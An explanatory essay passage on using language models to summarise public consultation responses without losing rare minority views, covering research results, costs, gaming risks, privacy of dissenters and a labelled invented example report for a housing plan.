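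Fish and colleagues tested the process on abortion policy, using long written answers from 100 US residents. The model's predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. A second sample of 100 people then rated the five statements, and 84 said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". This is a very good result for a divisive topic, but it is weak evidence about rare views, since a view held by 3% of people would account for only three of the 100. The process also began with a model summarizing each participant's answers, so an unusual reason could be lost before the model wrote any statements.

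In a later paper with a similar title, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) replaced the fixed number of statements with a word limit. With 100 people and 100 words, each person in effect controls one word. Three people can claim a statement of up to three words, such as "Keep weir audible," so this version can represent even a tiny group if its point is short enough. In tests on drug reviews and a town consultation, the method's average ratings were 3.4 to 3.9 out of 6, compared with 2.8 to 3.1 when GPT-4o wrote all the statements from a single prompt. But GPT-4o also predicted the ratings, and nobody asked the people themselves.

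Newly written statements are not always better than existing ones. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) tested ways of finding a single statement with broad support. On abortion, healthcare and the Electoral College, the AI-written statements served conservative voters worse than existing statements picked by a voting rule.

### What it costs to protect rare views

These methods make reports longer. The EU system produced 231 topics. At 20 words each, a list of them would take about 20 minutes to read, which is reasonable for an official who works on the subject. The list before topics were merged would take two hours, and most of its entries would each come from a single person.

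Rare views can also look more important than they are if they get as much space as common ones. Including counts of how often each view appears corrects this only if readers notice them.

A rule that protects rare views is also easy to exploit. A campaign would need a fifth of the participants to guarantee itself one of five statements, but only one comment to get a line in a section that lists every distinct reason. Duplicate filters won't catch a comment that nobody has copied. Officials can limit the damage by printing "1 person" beside the reason and checking the facts behind it before they act.

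The most serious risk of keeping minority content may be that it identifies the dissenter. Many people in the village could name the blind resident who walks to the surgery by the river. The EU system's dashboard lets users filter quotations by country, language, type of respondent and size of company, and a combination of filters can leave only one submission. That may be harmless where respondents agreed to publication, but in a staff survey, someone quoted about falsified safety checks could lose their job.

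The usual way to protect privacy is to hide any result that comes from fewer than a set number of people, such as five, but this would hide the views that a minority section exists to show. It is better to ask permission before quoting. If the person refuses, the report can leave out their words and personal details but still give the reason for their view. One trusted official can keep a record of the source.

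### The case for leaving some views out

Readers have limited time, and if a report includes everything, they have to summarize it themselves. They may do it badly, or give the report to another language model.

A summary can be fair to different groups without including every comment. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018), an early argument for fair summaries, reasoned that different social groups deserve fair representation partly because their tweets were of similar quality. Individual comments, however, differ in quality. Some concern a different field, some repeat a claim the council has already shown to be false, and some are abuse. When a decision depends on valid reasons, an official can fairly leave these comments out of the summary.

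Rarity alone is a poor reason to leave out a comment, because one stakeholder's insight is sometimes enough to change the outcome of an argument, as Consultation Guru observes. But whoever decides which comments are relevant may also be the target of their criticism. Report writers can reduce this risk by stating how many comments they left out and why, and by keeping those comments where others can read them.

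### A report on 100 responses

The following invented report applies these methods to Mill Field. Software counts the people, a person could check every quotation, and each response number would link to the original response. Some people gave several reasons, so the counts for each reason add up to more than the number of people.

| Position | People | Reasons, and how many people gave each | In one person's words | Source |
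|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the houses | 90 | Traffic 64, flooding 31, loss of green space 22, one rare reason (listed separately) | "The lane floods every winter as it is." | Response 17, and a list of all 90 |
| For the houses, if local people can afford them | 7 | High rents 6, young families leaving 3 | "My daughter can't afford to live where she grew up." | Response 52, and a list of all 7 |
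| For the houses as planned | 3 | More pupils for the school 3, one rare reason (listed separately) | "Without more children the school will close." | Response 88, and a list of all 3 |

A second table lists every reason that fewer than three people gave, whichever side they took.

| Rare reason | People | Position | In the person's words | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A terrace would block the sound of the weir, which a blind resident follows to the surgery | 1 | Against | "I won't hear the weir, and I'll have no way of knowing where I am" | Response 41, quoted with permission |
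| New residents would bring trade to the shop | 1 | For, as planned | "The shop needs forty more customers, not four." | Response 93, quoted with permission |

A note under the tables says that four people also commented on another site, and gives their response numbers.

The three people who support the plan get one row with a count of 3, so readers can see how few they are. The weir gets one line, while the main table shows that 64 people mentioned traffic. A planning officer can see that only one person raised the weir and that a pedestrian crossing would not address that person's concern.
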